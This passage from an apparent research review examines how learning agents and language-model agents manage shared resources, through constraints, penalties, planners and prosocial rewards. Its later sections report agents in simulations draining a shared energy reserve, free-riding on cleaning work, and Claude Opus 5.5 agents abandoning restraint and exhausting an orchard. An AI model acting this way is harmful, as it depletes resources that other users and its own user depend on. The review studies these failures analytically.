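A floor of 50 rules out B (immediate depletion) and D. It still allows A, C (unequal restraint) and E (one fisher shut out), so a designer who cares how the fishers divide the catch also needs a welfare function that favours equality.

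The floor must also apply to every harvest, whereas many learning methods limit only a long-run average. Amaya-Corredor, Calvo-Fullana and Jonsson (2026), in *Scalable Constrained Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning via State Augmentation and Consensus*, consider averages suitable where brief excesses are acceptable, but on the lake they are not. If the fishers only had to leave 50 tons on average, they could leave about 54.5 tons in each of the first eleven months and empty the lake in the twelfth. They would still catch 600 tons, as in A.

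One solution is to count only shortfalls and require their average to be zero, so that a surplus in one month can't make up for a shortfall in another. *Constrained MARL for Coexisting TN-NTN Resource Allocation* (2026), which concerns communication networks, likewise replaces a limit at each step with a long-term average and sets the permitted average cost to zero. *SafeDiSTL* (Zheng, Singh and Mangharam, 2026) instead uses the worst violation in an episode, which on the lake would be the largest shortfall of the year.

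### A fixed price for missing fish

A designer can penalize low stocks instead of forbidding them. Suppose the group's training reward falls by p for each ton the stock is below 50 after a harvest. In the last month, each extra ton taken below 50 adds 1 to the reward and subtracts p. At p = 0.9 the group empties the lake, because this gives 650 − 45 = 605, while leaving 50 tons gives 600. At p = 1.1 it leaves 50 tons, because emptying the lake would give only 650 − 55 = 595. No value of p makes the group prefer to leave 25 tons, although a floor of 25 would make it do so.

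Setting the penalty rate slightly wrong can therefore remove all the protection, and the right rate depends on details that the designer may not know. If selfish fishers split the penalty equally, one who takes an extra ton bears only a fifth of the penalty for it, so the rate has to exceed 5. If the designer applies the penalty only once a year, to the amount by which the year's lowest stock falls below 60 tons, a rate between 1 and 12 leaves 50 tons, and only a rate above 12 leaves 60.

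A penalty of p times the square of the shortfall avoids the sudden jump. The group then stops 1/(2p) tons below the floor, where the added penalty for taking one more ton equals the value of that ton. With a floor of 50 tons and p = 0.05, the group leaves 40 tons, and doubling p raises this to 45. Increasing p further brings the remaining stock closer to the floor but never all the way to it.

### A price that adjusts during training

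Constrained reinforcement learning adjusts the price automatically. A constrained Markov game adds a cost at each step and a budget d for the total cost. The goal is to

maximise W subject to C ≤ d

where W is the group's welfare and C is its expected total cost in an episode. On the lake, the cost could be the shortfall below 50 tons, with a budget of zero. The agents train on

W − λ(C − d)

where λ, the Lagrange multiplier, is the price of the cost. After a round of training, the algorithm updates it:

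new λ = max(0, λ + η(C − d))

The price rises while the group exceeds its budget and falls while the group is below it. The setting η controls the size of these changes.

Suppose the price λ starts at 0, η is 0.006, and the group learns the best policy for each price before the next update. At first the group empties the lake in the twelfth month, so the shortfall C is 50. The price rises to 0.3, 0.6, 0.9 and then 1.2, when the group leaves 50 tons. The shortfall is then zero, so the price stops changing. The designer did not have to know in advance that the threshold was 1.

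If the budget permits a shortfall of 10 tons a year, the price ends up cycling through 1.20, 1.14, 1.08, 1.02 and 0.96. The group leaves 50 tons in the lake at the first four prices and none at the fifth, so its average shortfall is exactly 10 tons even though it empties the lake in one round out of five.

Practical methods usually change the penalty more slowly than the policies, which limits such swings. *Coordination Graphs for Constrained Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2026) also tests one trained model at a range of penalties, without retraining, to find how much reward is lost at each level of protection. On the lake, this would reveal only the extremes of 0 and 50 tons, because the group never prefers anything in between.

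The multiplier rises only after the agents break the constraint. This does no harm in a simulator, but a real lake could be depleted after the first round.

Agents that act separately may also have to agree on the multiplier. Amaya-Corredor and colleagues give each agent its current multiplier as an input and let neighbours exchange multipliers until they nearly match. They tested this on a simulated electricity grid and scaled it to 1,000 agents. The agents stayed within the grid's capacity and met demand, at a cost within 0.2% of a central controller's. Without the exchange, they stayed within capacity only by postponing demand indefinitely. The method assumes that one agent's actions don't change another's state, which is reasonable for thermostats that share a power line but not for fishers who share a stock.

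### Who bears the cost of a group limit

A floor determines how many fish remain, but not who has to catch less. Suppose it is the last month, the lake is full, and every fisher receives a penalty of 1.5 for each ton the stock falls below the 50-ton floor. Any division of the other 50 tons is an equilibrium. If four fishers take 45 tons between them, the fifth takes 5, because a sixth ton would add 1 to its reward but incur a penalty of 1.5. If the four take nothing, the fifth takes all 50.

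Cao, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Who Bears the Burden?*, make this division explicit. Each agent i gets a share ρᵢ of the responsibility, and the shares add up to 1. The price that agent i pays is

N × λ × ρᵢ

so equal shares give everyone the ordinary multiplier. If one fisher has a share of 0.1 and the others 0.225 each, with λ = 1.5, the first pays 0.75 per missing ton and the others about 1.69. The first fisher then takes the maximum of 50 tons, and the others take nothing. The lake keeps its 50 tons, as it does with equal shares.

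Their method, LiRA, learns the shares. It copies the agents partway through training, lets the copies train a little further, estimates how a change in the shares would affect the group's total reward, and discards the copies. Cao and colleagues also prove that, in a restricted class of games, changing the shares can change total welfare while every binding cost stays exactly at its budget. Neural-network agents do not meet the conditions of the proof, so they tested the method in four simulations:

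| Task | Agents | Total reward, equal shares | Total reward, learned shares | Cost, equal shares | Cost, learned shares | Budget |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cooling buildings | 3 | −16,870 | −14,510 | 28.4 | 28.7 | 28.8 |
| Managing inventory (millions) | 400 | −596.3 | −591.4 | 21.5 | 21.3 | 20.4 |
| Harvest | 7 | 42.7 | 50.3 | 33.2 | 36.8 | 68 |
| Driving | 4 | 49.7 | 64.3 | 1.02 | 0.89 | 1.00 |

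The inventory task had a second limit, which both versions met. The building task shows most clearly how the method can help. Two of the three buildings were too cold, so they could save electricity and become more comfortable by cooling less. In one run that the researchers examined closely, these two received shares of 0.40 and 0.39, while the third, which tended to be too warm, received 0.22. However, the result was sensitive to the method's settings, and three of the six nearby settings tested gave a lower total reward than equal shares.

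The Harvest result is weak evidence about how to divide a burden. The group's cost was only about half its budget, and a multiplier should fall towards zero when a group is that far below its limit, leaving almost nothing to divide. The shares may have mattered earlier in training, but the gain could also be due to chance, since there were only three runs per method and results varied widely under equal shares.

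Cao and colleagues choose the shares that maximise the sum of rewards, so the burden goes to whoever loses the least reward by bearing it. The unproductive fifth fisher in the earlier example would therefore not fish at all, as in E. A designer could choose the shares by maximin or Nash welfare instead, but the experiments did not include this.

Zheng and colleagues estimate how strongly each agent's action affected the worst constraint violation and divide the penalty in proportion. In their example, three robots carry a load towards an obstacle. If all three receive the same penalty, their corrections conflict and they get stuck, although only one needs to push sideways while the others continue forward. In a load-carrying task, the method completed between 1.6 and 5.1 times as many runs safely as other constrained methods.

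This method would not identify an overfisher on the lake, because every ton caught in a given month lowers the stock by one ton, whoever catches it. It would rate all five fishers as equally influential, so a fisher who took 50 tons would receive the same penalty as one who took none. It would be simpler to limit each fisher to 10 tons a month, which protects the stock and settles how the catch is divided, if someone can monitor individual catches.

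### Shipping with an emissions cap and a fairness term

Alqithami (2025), in *CH-MARL*, combined a group limit with a penalty for inequality in a simulation of five ships and eight ports. When total emissions exceed a cap, a multiplier rises and makes further emissions more costly. A separate penalty applies when some ships use much more fuel than others. The final results, averaged over three training runs, were:

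| Run | Reward | Emissions |
|---|---|---|
| No cap or fairness penalty | −4.730 | 4.730 |
| Cap only | −4.734 | 4.734 |
| Fairness penalty and storms | −11.409 | 4.100 |
| Cap, fairness penalty and storms | −11.378 | 4.072 |

The table doesn't support Alqithami's conclusion that the cap reduced emissions. Adding the cap alone left emissions practically unchanged. Emissions were lower in the two runs with storms and a fairness penalty, but they differed by less than 1% between the run with the cap and the run without it. The ships could also observe less in the run without the cap, so even this small difference may have another cause.

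The cap may never have taken effect. It was set at 800, far above the reported emissions of about 4.7, although the two figures may be in different units. In the run with only the cap, the reward is exactly the negative of emissions, which suggests that no penalty was applied. The table also does not show how equally the ships shared the fuel costs. The design has many agents at two levels, but the experiment trained only one learning agent, so it does not test how separate learners would respond to a common limit.

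### Rewards learned from a resilience score

A designer can rank whole episodes and let an algorithm find a reward that agrees with the ranking, instead of choosing a value for the stock. *Learning Incentive Structures for Cooperative Resilience in Multi-Agent Systems under Social Dilemmas* (Chacon-Chamorro, Giraldo and Quijano, 2026) used this method in a small version of Harvest with two agents and one tree of 16 apples. The researchers recorded 500 episodes of random behaviour. Halfway through each, they removed some apples but always left at least one.

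Each episode's score comes from comparing it with an undisturbed episode on four indicators: how much each agent ate, how many apples remained, how unequal consumption was, and how long agents went without food. The overall score is the harmonic mean of the four, which gives low values more influence than an ordinary average does. For example, three scores of 1 and one of 0.25 have an ordinary average of 0.81 but a harmonic mean of 0.57. The algorithm then searches for a reward function that gives more total reward to higher-scoring episodes.

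Agents trained on some of the learned rewards had high resilience scores but ate very few apples. The researchers therefore selected a hybrid reward that adds each agent's own consumption to a learned reward common to both agents. The learned part depends on six hand-picked features, including the number of apples left and the density of apples near each agent.

The main test lasted up to 5,000 steps and included three disturbances: a loss of apples, a period of slower regrowth, and a period in which one agent moved at random. The hybrid agents ate the last apple in 13.2% of 500 episodes, much less often than agents trained with standard methods. They also ate more in total. Their resilience score was significantly higher than that of agents rewarded only for their own apples, but not significantly higher than that of agents trained with QMIX.

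Chacon-Chamorro and colleagues repeated the process in a larger orchard with four agents and three trees:

| Training reward | Apples eaten | Episode length (steps, maximum 2,000) | Episodes in which agents ate the last apple |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hybrid | 22.9 | 1,923 | 6 of 50 |
| Own apples only | 16.7 | 1,450 | 25 of 50 |
| None (random actions) | 14.5 | 760 | 50 of 50 |

The hybrid agents conserved more and also ate more. The differences in food and episode length were statistically significant, but the difference in resilience score was not significant here.

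The researchers had compared 27 versions of the reward in the small orchard and chosen one partly by how rarely agents ate the last apple. This could make the chosen version look better than it is, though they reduced the risk by using new disturbances in the main test and then moving to a larger orchard. Calculating the scores also requires complete information about the orchard and the time of each disturbance. The learned reward puts fixed weights on features of the orchard, so it works more like a fixed penalty than like a minimum stock that agents must leave. It made collapse less common but did not rule it out.

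## Giving the welfare function to a planner or to each agent

A designer who has chosen a welfare function can give it to a planner, a separate agent or institution that sets quotas, taxes or prices for agents that each pursue their own return. The designer can instead build it into every agent's training reward, as with the team reward. On the five-fisher lake, a planner could set a quota of 10 tons a month for each selfish fisher, while the second design would train fishers to stop at 10 tons without a quota. Both lead to A (equal restraint) if everything works. They differ in what someone has to observe, what happens when one fisher takes more, and who holds power over the others.

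### A planner trained on imitations of people

In *Deep reinforcement learning can promote sustainable human behaviour*, Koster, Pîslar and colleagues (2025) trained a planner in simulation and then had it allocate a resource to real people. Four players share a pool that starts at its maximum of 200 units. Each round, the planner hands out units from the pool, and each player decides how many to keep and how many to return. Returned units grow by 40%, up to the pool's limit, and an empty pool never recovers. Players can't take units from the pool themselves, so the planner in effect sets their quotas.

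The researchers recorded people playing several hundred games under various fixed rules and trained neural networks to imitate them. The planner then learned by managing these imitations. Its only reward was the total that the players kept.

In the first test, 640 new participants played in groups of four for 40 rounds, without knowing in advance how long the game would last. Forty groups played under the learned planner and forty under each of three fixed rules. The first rule divided the whole pool equally, the second divided it in proportion to what each player had just put back, and the third divided half the pool each way.

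The fixed rules give players very different incentives. While the pool is below its limit, each unit a player puts back becomes 1.4 units. In the next round, that player gets a quarter of this, or 0.35 units, under equal shares and all 1.4 units under proportional shares.

| Rule | Units regained next round per unit put back | Games that lasted 40 rounds | Gini coefficient |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal shares | 0.35 | 5% | about 0.1 |
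| Half equal, half proportional | 0.88 | 30% | about 0.1 |
| Proportional shares | 1.40 | 60% | just under 0.4 |
| Learned planner | varies | 65% | just over 0.2 |

Groups under the learned planner kept about 150% more in total than groups under proportional shares, the best of the fixed rules. The low Gini coefficients in the first two rows mostly reflect games in which the pool soon ran out and everyone ended up with little.

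The share of games that lasted is almost the same in the bottom two rows, but no game under the proportional rule still had all four players at the end. Under that rule, a player who puts back nothing in one round gets nothing in the next, and so can never put anything back again. Players with very small allocations can also get stuck, because they can return only whole units. Often a single player was left to maintain the pool. Under the learned planner, more than half of the games that lasted still had all four players.

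The learned planner also withheld units from players who stopped contributing, but usually for only one to five rounds before making them a generous offer. It favoured contributors when the pool was low and divided units more equally when the pool was full.

### Why maximising the total led to sharing

The planner's objective gave no weight to equality. If every player put back five-sevenths of what they received, the pool would stay at 200 units and the group would keep about 57 units a round, however the planner divided the pool. Giving everything to one player would then score as well as equal shares, just as A and E (one fisher shut out) have the same sum in the lake example. The planner learned to share because of how people respond to what they receive.

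The pool's limit gives the planner one reason to spread units among players. Suppose the pool is full and the planner gives all 200 units to a very cooperative player, who puts back 90%. The 180 units returned would grow to 252, but the pool holds only 200, so 52 are wasted and the player has kept 20. If the planner instead gives half the units to players who put back only 50%, and the rest to the cooperative player, the group returns 140 units, which grow to 196. The pool is still nearly full, and the group has kept 60 units instead of 20. Koster and colleagues observed this effect. Bringing excluded players back once the pool had recovered moved the average share returned close to the ideal of 71%.

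Permanently excluded players also can't help refill the pool, and a pool that depends on one person is lost if that person stops contributing. In simulations without the 40-round limit, games lasted an average of 271 rounds under the learned planner and 105 under proportional shares, though lengths varied widely under both.

When recipients can stop contributing, even a planner that maximizes only the total has to give them a reason to continue. But when the total is part of each agent's own reward, an agent may keep contributing even if it receives nothing. The full-time cleaner in Clean Up went without apples because its training reward counted the ones that others ate. A selfish agent would stop cleaning if it got no apples, so a planner that wanted the river clean would have to reward it.

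The equality that results is only a by-product. The researchers wrote a simple rule that imitates the planner: divide a fraction w of the pool equally and the rest in proportion to contributions, where

w = (pool / 200)²²

The simple rule divides a full pool equally. The equal part falls to about 32% at 190 units and 10% at 180. In a second experiment with people, this rule matched the learned planner's total and had a lower Gini coefficient. A new planner, trained on the additional data, then achieved a higher total than the rule, but its groups were less equal. A designer who values equality for its own sake therefore has to include it in the objective.

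Players preferred the simple rule to the learned planner and judged it fairer and easier to understand. But the comparison gave the simple rule an advantage, because the researchers explained to players how that rule worked and told them only the goal of the learned planner.

In a final experiment, groups played three games in a row. Total earnings rose from the first game to the third under the new planner and fell under proportional shares, so people did not learn to exploit the planner as they gained experience with it. All participants came from the UK or the US, and results from groups of four in a short online game may not carry over to a real fishery.

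### Local pools, fish prices and taxes

*Exploring cooperation mechanisms via deep reinforcement learning in network common-pool resource games* (Oin, Zou and Wang, 2026) replaces the single pool with many overlapping ones. Each of 50 simulated individuals has a pool that it shares with its neighbours, and individuals have about four neighbours on average. Cooperators contribute resources to their own pool and their neighbours' pools. These contributions grow by up to half, and the planner divides each pool among its members. Individuals then tend to copy neighbours who earned more. Anyone whose resources fall too low can no longer cooperate.

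The fixed rules failed in much the same ways as before. Equal shares reduced cooperation to almost nothing, and proportional shares kept about half the population cooperating, with a Gini coefficient of about 0.65. A learned planner rewarded only for the population's average resources raised cooperation to nearly 100%, with a Gini coefficient of about 0.3. These last figures are for networks where a few individuals have many links, over runs of 200 steps.

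The planner needed guidance to find this policy. In eight training runs without guidance, average cooperation ended at 5%. When the planner began by imitating equal and proportional shares, average cooperation reached 61%. Cooperation exceeded 90%, in seven of eight runs, only when the planner also imitated a rule that shares more equally as the pool fills, adapted from the work of Koster and colleagues. The experiment is therefore stronger evidence that a planner can improve a good rule than that it can discover one.

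Oin and colleagues also simplified the learned policy into a rule based on how many links an individual has. The rule protects poorly connected individuals from falling too low to cooperate, rewards contributions from those with a moderate number of links, and redistributes resources away from the best connected.

A planner can also change what the harvest is worth while leaving agents free to choose how much they take. Danassis, Filos-Ratsikas and colleagues, in *AI-driven Prices for Externalities and Sustainability in Production Markets*, simulated eight fishers who harvest four kinds of fish and sell them to buyers. A planner sets the prices while the fishers learn how much to fish. The planner's reward is a weighted sum of the fishers' average revenue, the buyers' average benefit, a fairness index and a penalty when the most depleted stock falls below its natural level.

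The table gives the percentage change from the outcome under market equilibrium prices, at which buyers spend their whole budgets and every fish is sold. A negative number in the last column means healthier stocks.

| What the planner's reward included | Fishers' welfare | Buyers' welfare | Shortfall in stock |
|---|---|---|---|
| All four goals, equally weighted | −7% | −7% | −15% |
| Fishers' revenue only | −2% | −25% | −3% |
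| Buyers' benefit only | −73% | +15% | −11% |
| Stock only | −31% | +1% | −22% |
| Fairness only | −34% | +3% | −13% |

With equal weights, fishers and buyers each lose about 7% of their welfare, and the stock shortfall is 15% smaller. The experiment provides little evidence about how much fairness reduces total welfare, because the fishers had similar abilities and their returns were almost equal under every set of prices.

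Danassis and colleagues also prove that market prices can lead to depletion even when a single owner controls all the fishing and plans ahead. But in their five-year example, the buyers' total budget in the first month has to be about 47 times as large as in any later month. An owner who expects demand to fall this sharply has an obvious reason to sell everything early, so the example proves that this market failure is possible but doesn't show that it is common.

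In *Large Legislative Models* (2024), Gasztowtt, Smith and colleagues used a language model as the planner. It reads a description of the problem and a record of earlier policies and their results, then proposes a new policy, such as a schedule of tax rates. Self-interested agents train until they have adapted to the policy, and the planner receives a score, usually the sum of the agents' returns. The researchers tested two small models, GPT-4o mini and Gemini 1.5 Flash, on Commons Harvest, Clean Up and a third game. Both found good policies with fewer test episodes than five other methods. One of the five was the AI Economist, an earlier system in which a neural network sets tax rates for seven income brackets and redistributes the revenue.

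The count of test episodes excludes the many additional episodes that agents need to adapt to each new tax. In a simulator these take only computing time, but in a real fishery the effect of one tax schedule might take years to appear, and a bad schedule could empty the lake in the meantime.

### Evolving a reward that agents share

The alternative is to change each agent's own reward so that it has a reason to consider the group. *Evolving Intrinsic Motivations for Altruistic Behavior* (Wang, Hughes and colleagues, 2019) uses evolution to find the training reward for groups of five agents in Harvest and Cleanup. Each agent has a policy network, which chooses its actions, and a reward network, which uses every agent's recent rewards to calculate a term that is added to the agent's own reward.

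The policy and reward networks evolve separately. In each episode, five different policy networks play together, each with a copy of the same reward network. The policies learn from the modified reward. Evolution favours policies whose own agent had a higher return and reward networks whose group had a higher total return. The group's total therefore determines which reward functions survive, but no agent receives it as a training signal.

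Without reward networks, groups earned nothing in Cleanup and about 400 points in Harvest, roughly what agents get by eating apples as fast as they can. With shared reward networks, groups did about as well as with the envy and guilt penalties Hughes and colleagues designed by hand. In Cleanup, the evolved function mostly rewarded an agent when other agents earned rewards. The Harvest function was more complicated, perhaps because agents there must also avoid overharvesting.

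When each agent instead had its own reward network, selected by evolution based on that agent's earnings, the networks tended to evolve to reward selfish behavior. Groups then did no better than the baseline in Cleanup and only moderately better in Harvest. Individually evolved rewards worked well only when the researchers grouped cooperative agents together. They measured cooperation by time spent cleaning in Cleanup and by earnings below the group average in Harvest.

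### Generous agents in mixed company

Agents trained by different developers will probably not share one reward function. In *Dynamics of Moral Behavior in Heterogeneous Populations of Learning Agents* (2024), Tennant, Hailes and Musolesi mixed nine types of learner in populations of 16. One type is selfish, four are prosocial and four are antisocial. Each population has eight agents of one type and one agent of each of the other eight types. Agents choose partners based on everyone's last move, then play a Prisoner's Dilemma with the payoffs that Leibo and colleagues used. The agents don't draw on a shared resource, so the study tests whether they exploit each other but not whether they would deplete a resource.

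Cooperation reached about 70% when most agents were either utilitarian (rewarded for the pair's total payoff) or kind (rewarded for cooperating with anyone). Prosocial agents generally earned less in the game than selfish and antisocial ones.

The lowest earners followed a norm against defecting on someone who had cooperated in the previous round, with a penalty for breaking it and no reward for keeping it. This penalty seems to protect cooperators, but it led the agents to choose partners who had just defected, because they could not break the norm with such a partner. They then cooperated anyway and let their partners exploit them.

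The selfish agent cooperated about 40% of the time in the population where most agents were equality-minded. In most other populations it learned to defect almost always, and among utilitarian agents its cooperation fell to about 10% in the second half of training. However, the mostly equality-minded population had less cooperation overall than the utilitarian or kind ones. Equality-minded agents cooperate less predictably because mutual defection also gives equal payoffs.

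Generous agents can fail to cooperate even without selfish ones around, if they don't know how generous the others are. Hashidate (2026), in *Social Preferences and Cooperation*, analyses a single round of the Prisoner's Dilemma in which each player adds w times the other's payoff to its own and doesn't know the other's w. Let T be the payoff for exploiting a cooperator, R for mutual cooperation, P for mutual defection and S for being exploited. A player who thinks the other will cooperate with probability q does best to cooperate when

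w ≥ ((P − S) + qK) / ((T − P) − qK)

where K = (T − R) − (P − S). The first part of K measures greed and the second measures fear.

In the game that Tennant and colleagues use, greed and fear are each worth 1 point, so K is zero and the required weight is one third whatever a player expects the other to do. A utilitarian agent, with w = 1, therefore does best by cooperating even with a player who is certain to defect, which makes it easy to exploit.

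Expectations matter when fear is stronger. In Hashidate's example, R is 1, P is 0, S is −2 and T is 2. To cooperate, a player needs a weight of 1 if sure that the other will defect, but only one third if sure that the other will cooperate. If players' weights are spread evenly between these values, universal cooperation and universal defection are both equilibria. Players who guard against having misjudged others' generosity may also stop cooperating, even if their estimate was right.

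The lake has a similar structure when fishers choose between always asking for 10 tons and always asking for 50. A fisher who is sure that the other four will ask for 10 does best by also asking for 10, even if it has no concern for them. If it is sure that they will ask for 50, it loses 10 tons by switching to 10 and the others gain 10 tons in total, so only a fisher with a weight of at least 1 has no reason to ask for 50. One advantage of a planner is that an enforced quota would remove the uncertainty about what the others will ask for.

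### Whether generous rewards can last

These results suggest a general argument against relying on each agent's concern for others: selfish agents do better among generous ones, so they will eventually replace them. It has three premises:

1. Whatever rewards the others have, an agent earns more with a selfish reward than with a generous one.
2. Rewards that earn an agent more will spread, because developers, users or an evolutionary process copy the most successful agents.
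3. An agent's reward doesn't affect which other agents it shares the resource with.

The lake illustrates how the argument works. Suppose selfish fishers ask for 20 tons a month, and generous ones catch only what they can while keeping the group's total at 50. If the selfish fishers alone exceed 50 tons, the generous ones stop fishing. The catches over twelve months are:

| Selfish fishers | Catch of each selfish fisher (tons) | Catch of each generous fisher (tons) | Total (tons) |
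|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | – | 120 | 600 |
| 1 | 240 | 90 | 600 |
| 2 | 240 | 40 | 600 |
| 3 | 53 | 0 | 160 |
| 4 | 30 | 0 | 120 |
| 5 | 20 | – | 100 |

Every switch raises the catch of the fisher who makes it, from 120 tons to 240 for the first, from 90 to 240 for the second, from 40 to 53 for the third, and so on. But by the end, each fisher catches 20 tons instead of 120. The first premise depends on the generous fishers making room for the others. A lone fisher who asked for 50 tons, while the others kept asking for 10, ended with only 54.

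A common reply denies the second premise: artificial agents don't evolve in this way, because a developer fixes the reward during training. A trained fisher does not become selfish because its neighbour is catching more, and if one developer supplies all five fishers, the lake stays in the first row. The reply is weaker when several developers compete. A fishing company that compares a boat landing 240 tons with one landing 90 will probably buy the first, and that choice selects for larger catches, as evolution would. Fixing the reward also doesn't protect generous agents from outsiders, as with the Kant-Q fishers that shared their lake with a defector.

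Sanctions and institutions make the first premise false, because they change what a selfish agent earns. If an authority charged fishers 1.5 tons for every ton above 10 a month, the first selfish fisher would gain 120 tons and lose 180 to the charge, and the second would gain 150 and lose 180, so neither would benefit from switching. Koster and colleagues' planner had a similar effect when it temporarily withheld units from players who stopped contributing. Agents can also impose sanctions themselves, as envious agents did with fines in Harvest, though at a heavy loss to the group.

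Sanctions may not rescue a group that has already become selfish. When four fishers are selfish, the one remaining generous fisher catches nothing. If it turns selfish too, it catches 20 tons in the only month before the lake is empty and pays a charge of 15, so it still gains 5. A large enough charge would prevent this. Someone also has to measure each fisher's catch and collect the charge, which the fishers' rewards don't provide for.

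The third premise fails if agents can choose whom they work with. If generous fishers can keep selfish ones off their lake, selfish fishers end up sharing lakes with each other and catch 20 tons each. Wang and colleagues obtained cooperation from individually evolved rewards this way, but the researchers, not the agents, did the sorting, and they had a reliable measure of cooperation. When Tennant and colleagues let norm-following agents choose their own partners, the agents chose defectors, so choosing partners helps only if agents have a reason to prefer cooperative ones.

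### Information and power

A planner usually needs more information in one place than an individual agent does. Oin and colleagues trained a planner that observes every individual's resources, contributions and links, and the contents of every pool. The price-setting planner observes the fish stocks, the fishers' effort, and the buyers' budgets and preferences, while each fisher observes only prices, its own effort and its own revenue. Approximate information may be enough. When Danassis and colleagues sorted the buyers' preferences into ten broad bands, welfare was 10% to 12% below the market baseline instead of 7%, and the stock shortfall was still smaller than under market prices.

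Some planners can work with very little live information. Gasztowtt and colleagues removed all observations from the AI Economist's tax-setting network, and its performance did not change. Fixed tax rates worked as well as rates that responded to what agents owned and traded. The planner still needed the results of earlier trials to find the fixed rates.

Building concern for others into each agent's reward means that every agent, rather than one planner, needs information about the others. Wang and colleagues assume that every agent can see exactly what the others have earned, which rival fishing companies would be unlikely to disclose. Rewards for particular actions require less information. A kind agent in the study by Tennant and colleagues needs information only about its own cooperation, so it can't distinguish a partner from an exploiter.

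A planner also concentrates power. In the pool game it can cut any player off completely, and in the fish market changing the weights to favour buyers reduces the fishers' welfare by 73%. An error in the planner's objective affects everyone at once. But people can see a published quota or tax and object to it. The preference for the simple sharing rule suggests that people care whether they can understand the rule that governs them.

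A developer who trains every agent on the same prosocial reward has comparable power and exercises it less visibly. The owner of a fishing boat might never find out that the boat's agent gives the other boats' catch a weight of 0.44. Letting owners choose their own agents' rewards would spread this power, but owners could then choose selfish rewards because those earn more, as the second premise of the instability argument assumes.

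## What the results imply for populations of AI agents

Aligning each AI agent with its own user is not enough to secure a good outcome for the users as a group. Developers mostly align agents one at a time, by training and testing each one to do what its own user wants. Even if this works perfectly, agents that share a resource will run it down and leave all the users worse off when each agent can get more for its user by taking more than the resource can replace.

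The argument doesn't show that collapse is likely. How likely it is depends on whether agents share resources of this kind, whether taking more benefits the user, and what agents do when the user's interest conflicts with the group's.

### Shared resources outside the laboratory

The best-documented case concerns computing capacity. *Learning Robust Social Strategies with Large Language Models* cites a 2025 report from the code-hosting service SourceHut about crawlers that collect training data for language models. Many crawlers competed to download from small code-hosting sites, and their combined traffic took some sites down. Willis and colleagues describe a more everyday case in which assistants working for different users all send requests to one online service with limited capacity. If too many send as many requests as they can, the service slows down for everyone. Users can't approve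 every request, so any restraint has to come from the policy each agent follows.

Unlike a fishery's stock, a server's capacity comes back as soon as the traffic stops, so heavy use today doesn't reduce what is available tomorrow. The crawlers are good evidence that automated systems can harm others through a shared resource, but they don't show that agents will deplete a renewable one. The evidence for depletion comes from simulations.

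### Agents that drain their own reserve

A resource user doesn't always gain by taking more than a sustainable share. On the five-fisher lake, a fisher whose neighbours all keep to 10 tons a month loses by emptying the lake. In *Draining the Energy Commons*, Bracale Syrnikov, Pierucci and colleagues (2026) tested whether language models recognise such a situation.

Four agents each manage the electricity of a small producer that has 7.25 kWh to spare by day and needs 10 kWh at night. Each producer is therefore 2.75 kWh short per round, and the group is 11 kWh short. The agents can draw on a shared reserve, add to it, store energy privately or switch off some of their demand, and the public grid covers the rest at a higher cost. The prompt included an instruction for each agent to keep its own supply going for as long as the run lasted. It also included a warning that heavy use could reduce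 future capacity for everyone, but no instruction to cooperate. The agents couldn't communicate, and they didn't know that a run lasted 24 rounds.

The reserve grows each round by

rS(1 − S/K)

where S is the energy in it, K is its capacity (60 kWh at the start) and r sets the speed of growth. Growth is fastest when the reserve is half full, at rK/4. The researchers varied only r in the main experiment, so that the reserve could replace at most 13.75, 11, 10 or 9.17 kWh a round.

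In tests run in July 2026, each group consisted of four copies of GPT-5.4-mini, Gemini-3.1-flash-lite or Grok-4.3. When the reserve could replace the 11 kWh that the group needed, all three models preserved it. When it could replace only 9.17 kWh, 29 of 30 groups practically emptied it, on average after 14 to 20 rounds. They then had to take energy from the grid, more than 93% of it in the second half of the run, so the agents had protected their early supply by reducing their own later supply.

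Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues also calculated what purely self-interested agents would do. With a discount factor of 0.95, they would preserve the reserve at every growth rate tested. With 0.90, they would drain it when energy was scarce. The calculation covers only simple policies and gives an approximate equilibrium, so self-interested agents may also reach other outcomes. Still, it suggests that the models served their users badly by draining the reserve, and that an agent that planned further ahead would have done better even with no concern for the others.

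Longer reasoning helped only one of the three models. Gemini's average shortfall below the reserve's most productive level fell from 46% to 10%, while the other two models showed no significant change.

### From GovSim to OpenSocialJax

Most groups of language models exhausted the resource in the original GovSim experiments of 2024. That result no longer holds for the simplest version of the problem. In two 2026 studies, described below, many groups preserved a similar resource when their members had equal power and the resource could support them all. Newer experiments test whether groups can still do so under harder conditions.

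Guo, Fang and colleagues (2026) rebuilt Cleanup and Harvest with hidden rules in *OpenSocialJax*. In their Cleanup, agents must discover which pairs of tools remove which kinds of waste. In their Harvest, agents must discover how an apple's colour and ripeness affect its value and how fast it grows back. Five agents play five trials of up to 400 steps under the same rules and keep notes from one trial to the next. They can't communicate, and each sees only its own rewards.

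The October 2026 study tested eight models: Claude Opus 5.5, GPT-6-Sol, GPT-6-Luna, Gemma 4 31B, GLM-5.3-Flash, DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, Qwen3.8-27B and Qwen3.5-4B. Claude Opus 5.5 had the highest return in both games and one of the most even distributions, so a high yield did not require an unequal division. But no model fully solved either game, and with only three runs per model, small differences between models mean little.

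In Harvest, every team ate its last apple before the trial ended. Teams of Claude Opus 5.5 made their apples last much longer than the other teams did because they waited for apples to regrow. They lasted longest in the second trial and did worse from the third trial on, when almost all of these agents concluded that restraint wasn't worthwhile. One wrote, "Saving apples for regrowth rarely pays; eat the good ones before rivals do", although its rivals were copies of the same model. Kant-Q relies on copies choosing the action that would be best if all of them took it, and these agents did not reason that way unprompted.

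In Cleanup, the effective number of cleaners measures how widely agents shared the cleaning. It equals 1/(s₁² + s₂² + … + s₅²), where sᵢ is agent i's share of the work. It is 5 when everyone does the same amount, and 2.5 when one agent does 60% and the others 10% each. The number fell over the trials for every model except the smallest. For Claude Opus 5.5 and Gemma 4, this was mostly specialisation, since total cleaning and returns stayed high. Teams of GPT-6-Sol, GPT-6-Luna, DeepSeek and Qwen3.8-27B cleaned less and earned less, and some agents wrote in their notes that they could leave the cleaning to others.

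Guo and colleagues then put five different models in one game. In Cleanup, Claude Opus 5.5 kept cleaning after noticing that others had stopped. Its return fell far below its return among copies of itself, and the models that cleaned least gained the most. The group collected more apples than any single-model team except Claude's. In Harvest, Claude Opus 5.5 stopped limiting its harvest, and the orchard ran out as quickly as it did under the weaker models.

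One willing agent can do much of the work in the public-goods game, but the commons game requires nearly all agents to limit their harvest. An agent that leaves apples for four others to eat doesn't help its user, so better planning alone wouldn't have saved this orchard, though it could have saved the energy reserve.

### Hundreds of agents

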